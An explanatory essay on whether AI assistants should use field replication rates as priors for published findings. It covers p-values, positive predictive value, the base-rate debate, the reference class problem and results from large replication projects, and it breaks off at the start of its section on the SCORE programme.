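# Should AI assistants use field replication rates as priors on published claims?

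## The question and the terms it needs

A field replication rate is the share of retested findings in a field that held up with new data. Psychologists, economists and cancer biologists have measured such rates. Anyone who reads research has to decide how much a field's record should count when judging one paper from it, and so does an AI assistant when someone asks whether a published finding is true. One proposal is that the assistant should start from the field's replication rate when deciding how far to believe a claim. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much it would improve accuracy and on whether it would give people an easy excuse to dismiss results they dislike.

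In an invented example, a user pastes in the abstract of a psychology paper. Eighty students took part. Half spent five minutes writing about a personal goal, the other half wrote about their morning, and then everyone solved anagrams. The goal writers solved 11.4 on average and the others 10.0, with p = 0.04. The user asks the assistant whether the effect is real.

### Credence, evidence and the p-value

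A useful reply contains a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence and write as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. A prior is the credence a person has before taking the evidence into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the usual rule for updating a prior, called conditionalization. Under this rule, a person lowers their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The rule doesn't determine which prior to start with, and philosophers call the question of which priors are reasonable, on which they disagree, the problem of the priors. Starting from a replication rate is a practical answer that uses a measured frequency instead of a hunch.

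The evidence in the user's abstract is the p-value. To calculate it, researchers compare their data with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here it would be that writing about a goal makes no difference to solving anagrams. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else in the statistical model, were correct. So if goal-writing did nothing, an experiment like this one would still produce a gap of 1.4 anagrams or more, in either direction, about four times in a hundred. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

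A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that there is only a 4% chance of no effect. The American Statistical Association issued *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) to correct this and similar errors. It explains that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that a value near 0.05 is weak evidence on its own. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that the calculation also assumes that nobody chose the analysis because its p-value was small. Suppose the researchers had measured five unrelated abilities and written up the anagrams because that result had a small p-value. The chance of at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower would then be about 18%, even if goal-writing had no effect on any of the five.

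Effect size is how large the difference is, and the p-value does not measure that either. If anagram scores in each group have a standard deviation of 3, a gap of 1.4 is a little under half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for five minutes of writing. A study of about 15,000 students could reach the same p = 0.04 with a gap of 0.1 anagrams.

Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. If goal-writing really adds 1.4 anagrams, an experiment with eighty students has a power of about 54%. If it adds 0.7, the power falls to about 18%. A second study of a real effect will therefore often fail to give a significant result. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even when two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will be significant at most 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and they will appear to disagree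 about one time in three.

### Three ways to check a finding

To check the anagram result, someone could ask the researchers for their data and rerun the same analysis. This tests reproducibility, which is whether the reported numbers follow from the data. They could also analyse the same data in another defensible way, such as by leaving out students who gave up halfway, which tests robustness. Or they could repeat the experiment with new students, which tests replicability, the property that a field replication rate measures. A replication can also use existing data that the original researchers did not use.

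These definitions follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The Center, an American nonprofit that coordinates large replication projects, concedes that it and other researchers have used the terms loosely. Some of its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, so by the current definitions they tested replicability.

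The labels matter because the three checks give different numbers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. Analysts reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them, and exactly the same result for 54%. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the data in their own way. Only 34% of these reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, though 74% led to the same conclusion. Of the papers that SCORE tested on new data, 49% replicated. An assistant that searched for a field's "reproducibility rate" could easily find the number for the wrong check and tell the user 74% instead of 49%.

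None of these checks settles whether a claim is true. Successful reproduction confirms that the researchers reported their analysis accurately, but it doesn't show whether anagrams are a good measure of anything. Replication is a harder test, but Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that an original study and its replication can share a design flaw, so that both produce the same result and researchers misinterpret it both times. A failed replication can also be a false negative.

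### Three policies for the assistant

There are at least three rules that an assistant could follow when the user asks about the anagram study:

- Face-value reading: treat a published significant result as almost certainly true.
- Flat field discount: give every published claim in a field the same credence, equal to the field's replication rate.
- Field prior plus study evidence: start from the distribution of true effects in the field, then update on what this particular study found.

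Under face-value reading, the assistant tells the user that the effect is real because the result is significant. If asked for a probability, it might say 0.96, misreading the p-value as the chance of being wrong. Many trained people reason this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants in total. In a 1986 survey, 70 academic psychologists judged six false statements about a result with p = 0.01. For three of the statements, 60% to 86% of the psychologists agreed. In a more recent study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

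Under the flat field discount, the assistant identifies the abstract as psychology, looks up the field's replication rate (49%, according to Tyner and colleagues), and answers that the odds are about even. It ignores the rest of the abstract, so it would give the same answer if the study had included 8,000 students or if p had been 0.00001.

Under the remaining policy, field prior plus study evidence, the assistant starts with an estimate of how large true effects in psychology tend to be, relative to the precision of the studies that look for them. It then weights each possible effect by how common it is in the field and how likely it would be to produce the reported p-value. For example, p = 0.04 could come from a large effect with slightly bad luck or a tiny effect with good luck. Averaging over all the possible effects with these weights gives the probability that a repeat of the study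 would succeed.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, did this calculation for psychology. They estimate that a result with p = 0.05 has a 0.22 chance of being significant again, in the same direction, in a repeat of the same size. The chance is 0.37 at p = 0.01 and reaches 0.8 at a p-value of about 0.00005. The user's p-value of 0.04 is between 0.01 and 0.05 but closer to 0.05, so the chance is closer to 0.22 than to 0.37. The assistant would therefore call the finding suggestive, put the chance of a significant repeat with another eighty students at roughly one in four, and add that the true gain is probably smaller than 1.4 anagrams.

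The one-in-four and 49% figures describe different events. The 49% is an average over findings of every strength, including some with very small p-values. Replications also tend to use larger samples than the original studies. In the studies whose effect sizes Tyner and colleagues could compare, the median sample was 545 people in the replications and 206 in the originals. Vu and Faridani estimate that the sample sizes in three earlier replication projects raised the success rate by 30% to 36% over what same-sized repeats would have achieved.

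Neither number is the probability that the effect exists, and Vu and Faridani explicitly warn against concluding that most barely significant findings are false. A medical example makes the difference easier to see. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, took the abstract of a 2019 trial on preventing MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterial infection. It reported a 30% lower hazard of infection in one group of patients than in the other, with p = 0.03. They read this result against a collection of 326,060 others from medical abstracts and reached these estimates:

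| Question about the trial | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would an identical repeat be significant in the same direction? | 30.8% to 33.4% likely |
| Does the true effect go in the reported direction? | at least 90.7% likely |
| How large is the effect? | about two-thirds of the reported estimate, on the scale of the analysis |

"Is it real?" could mean any of these. A user deciding whether the treatment helps at all should hear a figure close to 90%, while a researcher planning to repeat the trial at the same size needs the 31% to 33% range. The assistant has to work out which question the user is asking before it gives a number, or answer more than one.

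### What the question leaves out

All of this concerns single empirical findings, not conclusions that rest on many studies. Nobody should become less confident that smoking causes lung cancer because half of a sample of social science papers failed to replicate. Several studies can also provide stronger evidence together than any one of them does alone. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each find p = 0.10. None is statistically significant, but a standard method for combining them gives an overall p-value of 0.01. The National Academies' *10 Things to Know About Reproducibility and Replicability* lists systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question, among the important ways to gain confidence in a result. If twenty other experiments had tested goal-writing, the assistant should look at those before it considers psychology's replication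 rate.

Mathematics is also outside the question. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof step by step, so there is no need to estimate a theorem's truth from the record of other theorems in the field. Some empirical research has no usable rate either. Nobody can rerun a one-off event, and Tyner and colleagues excluded qualitative research and claims of no effect from their sample. Their 49% is a rate for positive, quantitative claims in psychology, so it is a poor guide to an interview study.

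### Why an assistant's rule matters more than a reader's

One person may trust abstracts too much and the next may be too sceptical, but an assistant applies the same rule in a very large number of conversations, so its mistakes all lean the same way. Suppose users ask about 100,000 different psychology findings, of which 49,000 would replicate. Under face-value reading, the assistant vouches for all 100,000, including the 51,000 that would fail a new test. Under the flat field discount, it gets the average right but gives even odds for the strongest findings in the field.

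Users also choose which abstracts to paste. Someone who asks only about findings they hope are wrong will see each one discounted, but never the findings they like. This is selective doubt, the habit of applying a reason for doubt to unwelcome results but not to equally weak welcome ones. It can happen even if the assistant treats every abstract alike.

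## What probability theory says about judging one claim by its field

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses like the one about goal-writing and anagrams, and 100 of them are true. If every study has a power of 0.5, about 50 of the true hypotheses will produce a significant result. So will about 45 of the 900 false ones, because a threshold of 0.05 lets through one false hypothesis in twenty. For a reader who sees only these 95 significant results, the chance that any one of the claims is true is 50/95, or about 0.53, even though nobody cheated or made a mistake.

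### The chance that a significant result is true

The same count works for any field. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, P the power of the studies and α the false-positive rate. The share of significant results that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value or PPV, is:

PPV = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

The numerator is the share of tests in which a true hypothesis reaches significance, and the denominator is that share plus the share in which a false hypothesis reaches significance. With π = 0.1, P = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the PPV is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 0.53.

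*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous. Its results depend heavily on π. If a treatment has an even chance of working before a well-run randomised trial, Ioannidis puts the chance that a positive result is true at about 85%. His example of a very low π is a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. There, a result that just reaches p = 0.05 raises a variant's chance of being a real cause from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000.

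The arithmetic is easier in odds, as Pauker (2005) pointed out in response in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*. The odds after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a significant result, this ratio is P/α. Suppose π is 0.1, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and α is 0.05. A power of 0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 10, so the odds become 10 to 9, which is a PPV of 0.53 again. A power of 0.2 gives a ratio of 4 and a PPV of 0.31. Even perfect power gives a ratio of only 20 and a PPV of 0.69. Pollanen (2026) stresses this ceiling in *The Certainty Bound*. With these values of π and α, no sample is large enough to make a bare verdict of "significant" more than 69% likely to be right.

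The calculation so far assumes that researchers report their results without bias. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise non-significant analyses that researchers report as significant, perhaps by dropping participants whose data don't fit the hypothesis or switching to a different outcome. If u is 0.1, the chance of a reported significant result rises slightly for true hypotheses, from 0.5 to 0.55, and almost triples for false ones, from 0.05 to 0.145. The PPV drops from 0.53 to 0.30.

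Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that Ioannidis uses only whether a result is significant and ignores its exact p-value, which matters a lot for a single paper. At a power of 0.5, a p-value of exactly 0.04 is about 4 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and a p-value of exactly 0.001 is about 46 times as likely. If π = 0.1, the chance that the hypothesis is true rises to 0.31 at p = 0.04 and 0.84 at p = 0.001. The ratio of 10 is an average over all significant results, and the anagram study's p of 0.04 is weaker evidence than that average. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that any p-value can replace 0.05 in his equations. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05,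 so strong results were not the norm.

The formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, although real effects come in every size. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification. The formula is still good enough for identifying several mistakes an assistant could make with a replication rate.

### Bird's base-rate argument

In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, Bird (2021) uses the formula to argue that failed replications should not have surprised anyone. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a case by a striking piece of evidence while ignoring how common such cases are. In one experiment, researchers told sixty Harvard medical students that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that a test for it is 95% accurate. Almost half of the students said that a patient who tests positive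 has a 95% chance of having the disease. Only eleven gave the correct answer, which is about 2% because false alarms among the 999 healthy people far outnumber the one sick person.

Bird thinks scientists have made the same mistake about their own results. He describes a Professor S, who works in a difficult new area where only 10% of her hypotheses are true. Her experiments give the right answer 95% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false, which makes them much more accurate than most psychology studies. Even so, only 68% of her significant findings are true. When other teams retest them, about a third fail, and she looks careless although she has done nothing wrong.

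The argument works only if π is low in the fields with replication problems, and Bird gives several reasons to think it is. Physicists expected to find the Higgs boson because it followed from a theory that had already passed many tests, whereas the idea that bapineuzumab would treat Alzheimer's was a hopeful guess based on a disputed theory of what causes the disease. Social psychologists often have no underlying theory to work from. One team took the phrase "thinking outside the box" and tested whether people become more creative when they sit outside a large box. Researchers also copy earlier successes. The psychologists who claimed that expansive "power poses" change people's hormones and appetite for risk were partly inspired by a finding that smiling makes people enjoy things more, which itself later failed to replicate. Bird calls this a falsity feedback effect, in which false positives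 become models for new hypotheses, which are more likely to be false too.

Bird thinks the usual explanations for failed replications matter less than people assume. Raising power from 0.5 to 1 lifts the PPV only from 0.53 to 0.69 when π is 0.1. Publication bias cannot create false positives by itself. Even if journals printed only significant results, most of those results would be true if researchers tested well-founded hypotheses against a strict threshold. Bird accepts that questionable research practices and fraud cause some of the failures, but he says nobody knows what proportion.

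Bird thinks better hypotheses or a stricter threshold would help more. For 95% of Professor S's positive results to be true, she would need an α of about 0.0056 instead of 0.05. A third option, which Bird calls quietism, is to accept that young sciences are often wrong and lower one's credence in their results. An assistant that used a field prior would be doing something close to this.

Judging by the abstract of *Misunderstanding the replication crisis*, Twardy (2023) objects that Bird "merely states the problem": if most tested hypotheses are false, many published findings will be false, and that is the crisis. He is right that the mathematics was not new. But Bird mainly argues that a failed replication does not show that the original scientists did poor work, and Twardy's objection does not refute that.

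Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, makes more serious objections. One is that "biomedical hypotheses" is too broad a group to have a useful π. He takes the priors that Ioannidis assumed for different kinds of research and works out the PPV for each, leaving bias aside:

| Type of research | Assumed π | Power | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controlled trial | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
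| Meta-analysis | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Exploratory epidemiology | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Massive exploratory search | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

If Bird means an average over all of these types, he needs to know what share of the literature each one makes up, and he does not give those shares.

Autzen also thinks Bird underrates selective reporting. He cites a comparison of large heart-disease trials funded by the same American institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% found a benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their plans in advance, 8% did. Registering a plan does not make a hypothesis less likely to be true, so base rates alone do not easily explain this drop. If the trials had a power of 0.8 and no bias, the share of treatments that worked would have had to fall from about 70% to under 10%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes, such as better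 standard care for the control groups, but it is hard to believe that the hypotheses became that much less likely to be true.

Nobody can observe π directly, either. Bird concedes that he would be begging the question if he inferred a low π from failed replications and then used it to explain them. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, took researchers' bets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate and worked backwards through the formula to a median prior of 8.8%. That is close to the 10% that Bird assumes for Professor S, but it is not independent support because it was derived from bets about replication. Statisticians can also estimate priors without bets, from large collections of published results.

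Low base rates and selective reporting both reduce the confidence that a typical significant result deserves. The dispute over which is the main problem therefore matters less to an assistant judging the average claim than to one judging a particular claim. The assistant should ask whether the hypothesis was plausible before the study if the main problem is low base rates, or whether the researchers registered their analysis in advance if it is selective reporting.

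### A replication rate is not a truth rate

Tyner and colleagues' rate of 49% does not mean that 49% of the findings are true. Some true findings fail to replicate because the second study misses the effect, and a few false ones replicate by luck. Let T be the share of published results that are true, and w the power of the replications to detect the effects that are real. The replication rate R is then:

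R = Tw + 0.025(1 − T)

The false-positive rate here is 0.025 and not 0.05 because a replication counts as a success only if it is significant in the original direction, and chance results go the wrong way half the time. Rearranging the formula gives T = (R − 0.025) / (w − 0.025). With the replication rate at 0.493, which is the 49% before rounding, T depends almost entirely on what one believes about w:

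| Power of the replications for true effects (w) | Share of published results that are true (T) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |

The same measured rate is therefore compatible with a literature that is about half false and with one that is almost entirely true. An assistant that used 0.49 as its credence that an effect exists could be wrong by a little or a lot, depending on a number it doesn't know.

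The power that replication teams report tends to overstate w, because they usually calculate it from the published effect, which tends to be too large. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology*, imagine a field in which half of the tested hypotheses are true, the true effects are half a standard deviation, and the original studies have a power of 0.5. With no questionable practices, 91% of the significant results are true. But a study with that little power reaches significance only when it happens to overestimate the effect, so the average effect among significant results is 0.79 standard deviations instead of 0.5. A replication planned to have 92% power to detect an effect of 0.79 has only 63% power to detect one of 0.5. As a result, only 58% of the significant findings replicate, even though 91% are true.

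Wilson and Wixted were responding to a project by the Open Science Collaboration, which retested 100 psychology studies and reported a replication rate of 36%. Many commentators took this to mean that nearly two-thirds of the original findings were false. In a second version of the model, the replication teams' materials differ a little from the originals and slightly weaken the true effects. The expected replication rate then falls to 45%, which is still above the reported 36%. For the model to produce 36% with 91% of the findings true, the replications would need a power of only about 0.39. Wilson and Wixted suggest that questionable practices in the original studies, imperfect replications or both could explain the remaining gap.

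Pollanen explains the same 36% with much more pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that 10% of the tested hypotheses were true and that the original studies had a power of 0.35, which makes 44% of the significant results true. If the replications had a power of 0.75, about 36% of them would succeed. He uses a false positive rate of 0.05 instead of 0.025, which barely changes the answer. His model fits the 36% better than Wilson and Wixted's, but he acknowledges that many other combinations of assumptions would fit it too. We can't tell from the replication rate alone whether 44% or about 91% of the significant results were true.

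### Counting significance twice

A more tempting mistake is to treat the replication rate as a prior and then update it on the paper. For example, an assistant starts with psychology's rate, 0.49, and reads that the result is significant. A significant result from a study with a power of 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 10, so the assistant multiplies the odds of 0.49 to 0.51 by 10, gets 4.9 to 0.51, and reports a credence of 0.91.

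This is wrong because replication teams chose findings that were already significant. The 0.49 is the success rate among significant results, so it already accounts for significance. Multiplying by 10 counts significance twice, which undoes most of the correction the field rate was supposed to provide and leaves the user with nearly the same answer as taking the claim at face value.

Dreber and colleagues estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true at each stage of testing. For the 44 psychology studies, the median was 8.8% before the original experiment and 56% after its significant result. After a replication, the median was 98% for the findings that held up and 6.3% for those that did not. A likelihood ratio for significance applies to the update from 8.8% to 56%. A field replication rate describes findings after that update.

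The assistant can still adjust the replication rate for anything that distinguishes the paper from other significant papers in the field. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the findings that replicated had originally reported p below 0.001, compared with 10% of those that failed. A p-value that small would then be three times as common among findings that replicated, and would raise the chance of replication from 0.49 to 0.74. If p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 were three times as common among the failures, a finding in that range, like the anagram result, would drop from 0.49 to 0.24. In both cases the assistant compares significant results with other significant results, so it doesn't count any evidence twice.

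### How several studies add up

Likelihood ratios from independent studies multiply, so credence can climb quickly even from a low start. The table shows the probability that a hypothesis is true after successive significant results, starting from a prior of 0.1:

| Independent significant results | Each with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Each with a likelihood ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
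| 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

With a ratio of 10, two good studies are enough to raise the hypothesis's probability above 69%, the maximum that a single finding of significance could give, and three make the hypothesis close to certain.

Heavy selective reporting can reduce the likelihood ratio to about 2. Pollanen models researchers who run one analysis after another and report the first that reaches significance. If they have ten independent analyses to try, each with a power of 0.5, they will almost always get a significant result when the hypothesis is true, but they will also get one 40% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2.5, even though every paper they publish still reports p below 0.05. Two such papers together are weaker evidence than one study without selective reporting.

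The number of studies that found nothing also matters. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extend Ioannidis's formula to questions that several teams have tested. Suppose there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and ten studies with a power of 0.8 test one of them. If at least three of the studies are significant, the hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true. If we know only that at least one is significant, the chance is 20%, because ten attempts at a false hypothesis will produce a significant result about 40% of the time. A user who pastes in one significant abstract may have found the only success among ten attempts. Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that their calculation works only if researchers report all of their results. An assistant that cannot see the failures cannot tell whether the abstract is one of several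 successes or the only one.

The same calculation applies to failed replications, and how much one lowers the credence depends on its power. Suppose the credence in a finding is 0.53 and a replication then fails. If the replication had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the credence should fall to about 0.10. If it had only a 50% chance, the credence should fall to about 0.36. An assistant that reports "this failed to replicate" without looking at the size of the replication leaves out most of what the user needs.

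This multiplication assumes that the studies are independent. Three experiments from one laboratory, with the same anagrams and the same pool of students, can share a flaw. If they do, the second and third add less evidence than the table shows.

### Which field does a claim belong to?

The anagram study can be grouped with psychology studies, studies of motivation, experiments on students, studies with fewer than 100 participants, or results with p between 0.01 and 0.05. Each group has its own replication rate, so the assistant's answer would depend on which one it used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

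Autzen gives a medical example of how much the choice of group can matter. A middle-aged gay man in London takes an HIV test that misses 3% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In the figures Autzen uses, 2.3 in 1,000 men in the United Kingdom had HIV, and with that base rate a positive result means a 2% chance of infection. Among gay and bisexual men in London, 135 in 1,000 had it, and with that base rate the same positive result means a 60% chance, about 30 times higher.

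A broad average can hide just as much in research. Using Pollanen's numbers, imagine a field in which half of the studies test long shots, with a π of 0.02, and the other half test better-supported ideas, with a π of 0.18. The power is 0.8 throughout. Of the significant results in the whole field, 64% are true. But the figure is 25% for the long shots and 78% for the better-supported ideas, so 64% is a poor guide to any actual paper. (Pollanen argues that mixing the two groups also lowers the field's overall reliability. It doesn't, if one counts published findings: the better-supported half produces more of them, and the total stays at 64%.)

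Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, described the ideal class as homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probability. If small and large studies in a class replicate at different rates, for example, the class is not homogeneous and the assistant should split it.

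Reichenbach's rule is sensible, but narrowing the class soon leaves too little data. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports that 14 of 26 claims replicated, or 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 73%. If the assistant narrowed this fairly broad class to online experiments on motivation with a p-value near 0.04, it might have two or three cases left, or none. The rule also fails when classes overlap. Suppose small studies replicate 35% of the time and preregistered studies 70% of the time, and a user asks about a small preregistered study. If nobody has retested enough studies of that kind, the rule gives no answer, because neither of the remaining classes is narrower than the other.

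Treating the probability as a degree of belief does not solve the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises on every major interpretation of probability, and *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape them.

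Statistical methods can make the choice of reference class less arbitrary. In 2009, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed choosing among reference classes the way statisticians choose among models, according to a University of Kent blog post. One common criterion rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra category. An assistant's developers could use it to check whether splitting psychology into subfields improves predictions of replication enough to justify the added complexity.

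Partial pooling avoids having to pick one class. Developers estimate a rate for the narrow class, then move it toward the wider field's rate, moving it further when the narrow class has less data. Suppose 2 of 8 retested findings in a subfield replicated, or 25%, while the whole field's rate is 49%. If developers give the field's rate the weight of 20 additional studies, the pooled estimate is (2 + 9.8) / 28, or 42%. If 20 of 80 had replicated, which is also 25%, the pooled estimate would be 30%, closer to the subfield's own rate because there is more data behind it. Developers can estimate how much weight to give the field's rate from how much subfields differ from one another. If they barely differ, the weight should be large.

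This is better than Reichenbach's rule because it needs no cut-off at which statistics become reliable, and it can handle the small preregistered study by combining what is known about small studies with what is known about preregistered ones. But someone still has to decide which features to include and which studies belong to the same field. Those decisions matter most where data are scarce, and they let a user pick whichever class gives the answer they want.

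Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, are more optimistic about systems that make many predictions. Suppose two models both match the known success rates for every class anyone has checked, yet often disagree about individual cases. Roth and Tolbert gather the cases where one model gives a clearly higher probability than the other and treat them as a new reference class. The models cannot both be right about the average outcome in that class, so the data will show that at least one is wrong, and its developers can correct it. Each correction makes the model more accurate, and repeating the process eventually brings the two models into near agreement.

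This removes much of the arbitrariness across thousands of answers, though not for any single one, and it requires a lot of data. In Roth and Tolbert's example, getting two fairly good models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases takes up to about 34,000 cases with known outcomes, whereas the Open Science Collaboration retested 100 studies. For now, two sensible assistants could give different probabilities for the anagram finding, and there would not be enough replications to show which was closer.

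### Judging a study on its own merits

Some people will object to the whole approach because it counts other psychologists' failures against the anagram study's researchers, who did not run those experiments.

The objection is strongest when the subject is a person. In a standard example from legal philosophy, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. Any given spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, but most people would think it unjust to hold one liable on that basis alone. Roth and Tolbert also describe how a white woman at a Washington club handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the club, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black, but they all wore uniforms and Franklin did not. She relied on a crude class, Black people at the club, when she could see much better evidence in his lack of a uniform.

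An assistant can make the same kind of mistake by applying psychology's replication rate to a large, preregistered study with a tiny p-value. That is a good argument against the flat field discount, but the assistant still needs a prior, because nobody can get from a p-value to a probability without one. Anyone who refuses to look at the field's record has to guess that prior. For example, someone who says that a single significant result from a study with a power of 0.5 is 95% likely to be true has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that about two-thirds of the hypotheses the field tests are true.

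A subtler version of the objection comes from philosophers who think evidence should be about how well a hypothesis has been tested, not how often similar hypotheses turn out to be true. In announcing a forum on *How Can We Improve Replicability?*, Error Statistics (2021) paired Bird's paper with a section of Deborah Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* under the title "Positive Predictive Value: Fine for Luggage". Airport staff who screen thousands of bags need to know how often an alarm is right, but a scientist investigating one hypothesis is asking whether this experiment could have shown it to be false.

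An assistant is in both positions. It answers questions about many papers, so its overall accuracy matters, as it does for the airport staff. But the user has asked about one paper, so the assistant should describe that paper's sample and controls and say whether anyone registered the analysis, as well as give a probability. It should not treat a low probability as an accusation, since Professor S's false findings came from careful work.

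The better the study, the less the field prior matters. Suppose one assistant starts from a π of 0.1 and another from 0.5. After a single result with a likelihood ratio of 4, such as the anagram study's, their credences are 0.31 and 0.80. After evidence with a combined ratio of 1,000, they are 0.991 and 0.999.

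## What large replication projects found

Field replication rates come from a small number of large projects. Each rate depends on how the researchers chose the findings, the statistical power of the replications, and what counted as a success. An assistant that quotes a rate without knowing these details can easily apply it to the wrong kind of paper.

### Psychology and economics, 2015 to 2018

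The best-known rate comes from psychology, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015). The project started with the 488 articles that three leading journals published in 2008. The organisers offered 158 of them to volunteer teams, in small batches to limit cherry-picking, and the teams completed 100 replications by the deadline. By default, the teams repeated the last experiment in each article, on the theory that researchers often report a preliminary one first. They asked the original researchers for materials and comments, and registered their plans before starting.

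Of the 100 original findings, 97 were positive, meaning that the researchers had claimed an effect. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect effects of the published size. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 should have been significant again. Only 35 were, or 36%. The average effect halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to one of 0.20. (A correlation, written r, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Researchers can convert most results to this scale.)

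Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments that two top economics journals had published between 2011 and 2014. Each replication had at least 90% power. Eleven (61%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects averaged 66% of their original size. In Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), Colin Camerer said that only four of the seven failures were clear. The other three had large effects that fell short of significance.

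In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen (62%) replicated, and the average effect was half its original size. False positives caused only part of this shrinkage. The team estimated that real effects were 71% of their published size, so the original papers had overstated even these by about 40%.

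Rates from so few studies are imprecise. Eleven successes out of 18 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 39% to 80%.

### Laboratory biology

Replications were harder to carry out in cancer biology. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments on cells and animals from 53 high-impact papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly accessible for only 4 of the 193 experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 50 completed experiments tested 158 effects, including 22 findings of no effect, which most replication projects leave out.

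*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) reports success rates between 0 and 40% for earlier projects in laboratory biology, including the cancer project, and its own results were similar. The Initiative, a network of Brazilian laboratories, sampled experiments from papers published between 1998 and 2017. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze for testing anxiety in rodents. The organisers assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories, which planned their replications without knowing which paper the experiment came from or what the result had been. A committee that had not seen the new results then rejected replications with serious flaws, leaving 90 replications of 45 experiments.

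When the organisers combined the laboratories' results, 9 of the 45 experiments (20%) showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Four other criteria gave replication rates of up to 44%. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

Some of these failures probably had more to do with the replications than with the originals. The laboratories planned for 95% power, but their measurements varied much more than the published ones, so many of the tests had less power than intended. Among the 35 experiments that ended up with at least 80% power, 26% replicated by the significance criterion. After releasing a first version of the paper, the organisers also found that they had made mistakes in compiling the data, and they revised the data for 26 of the 143 replications carried out. The rate is still low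 after these corrections, but it covers only three methods in one country, so an assistant should not quote it as the replication rate of biology.

### SCORE

The 49% figure for psychology comes from SCORE, the largest of these projects. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it to develop automated ways of judging how much to trust research claims, and the replications provided the test cases.

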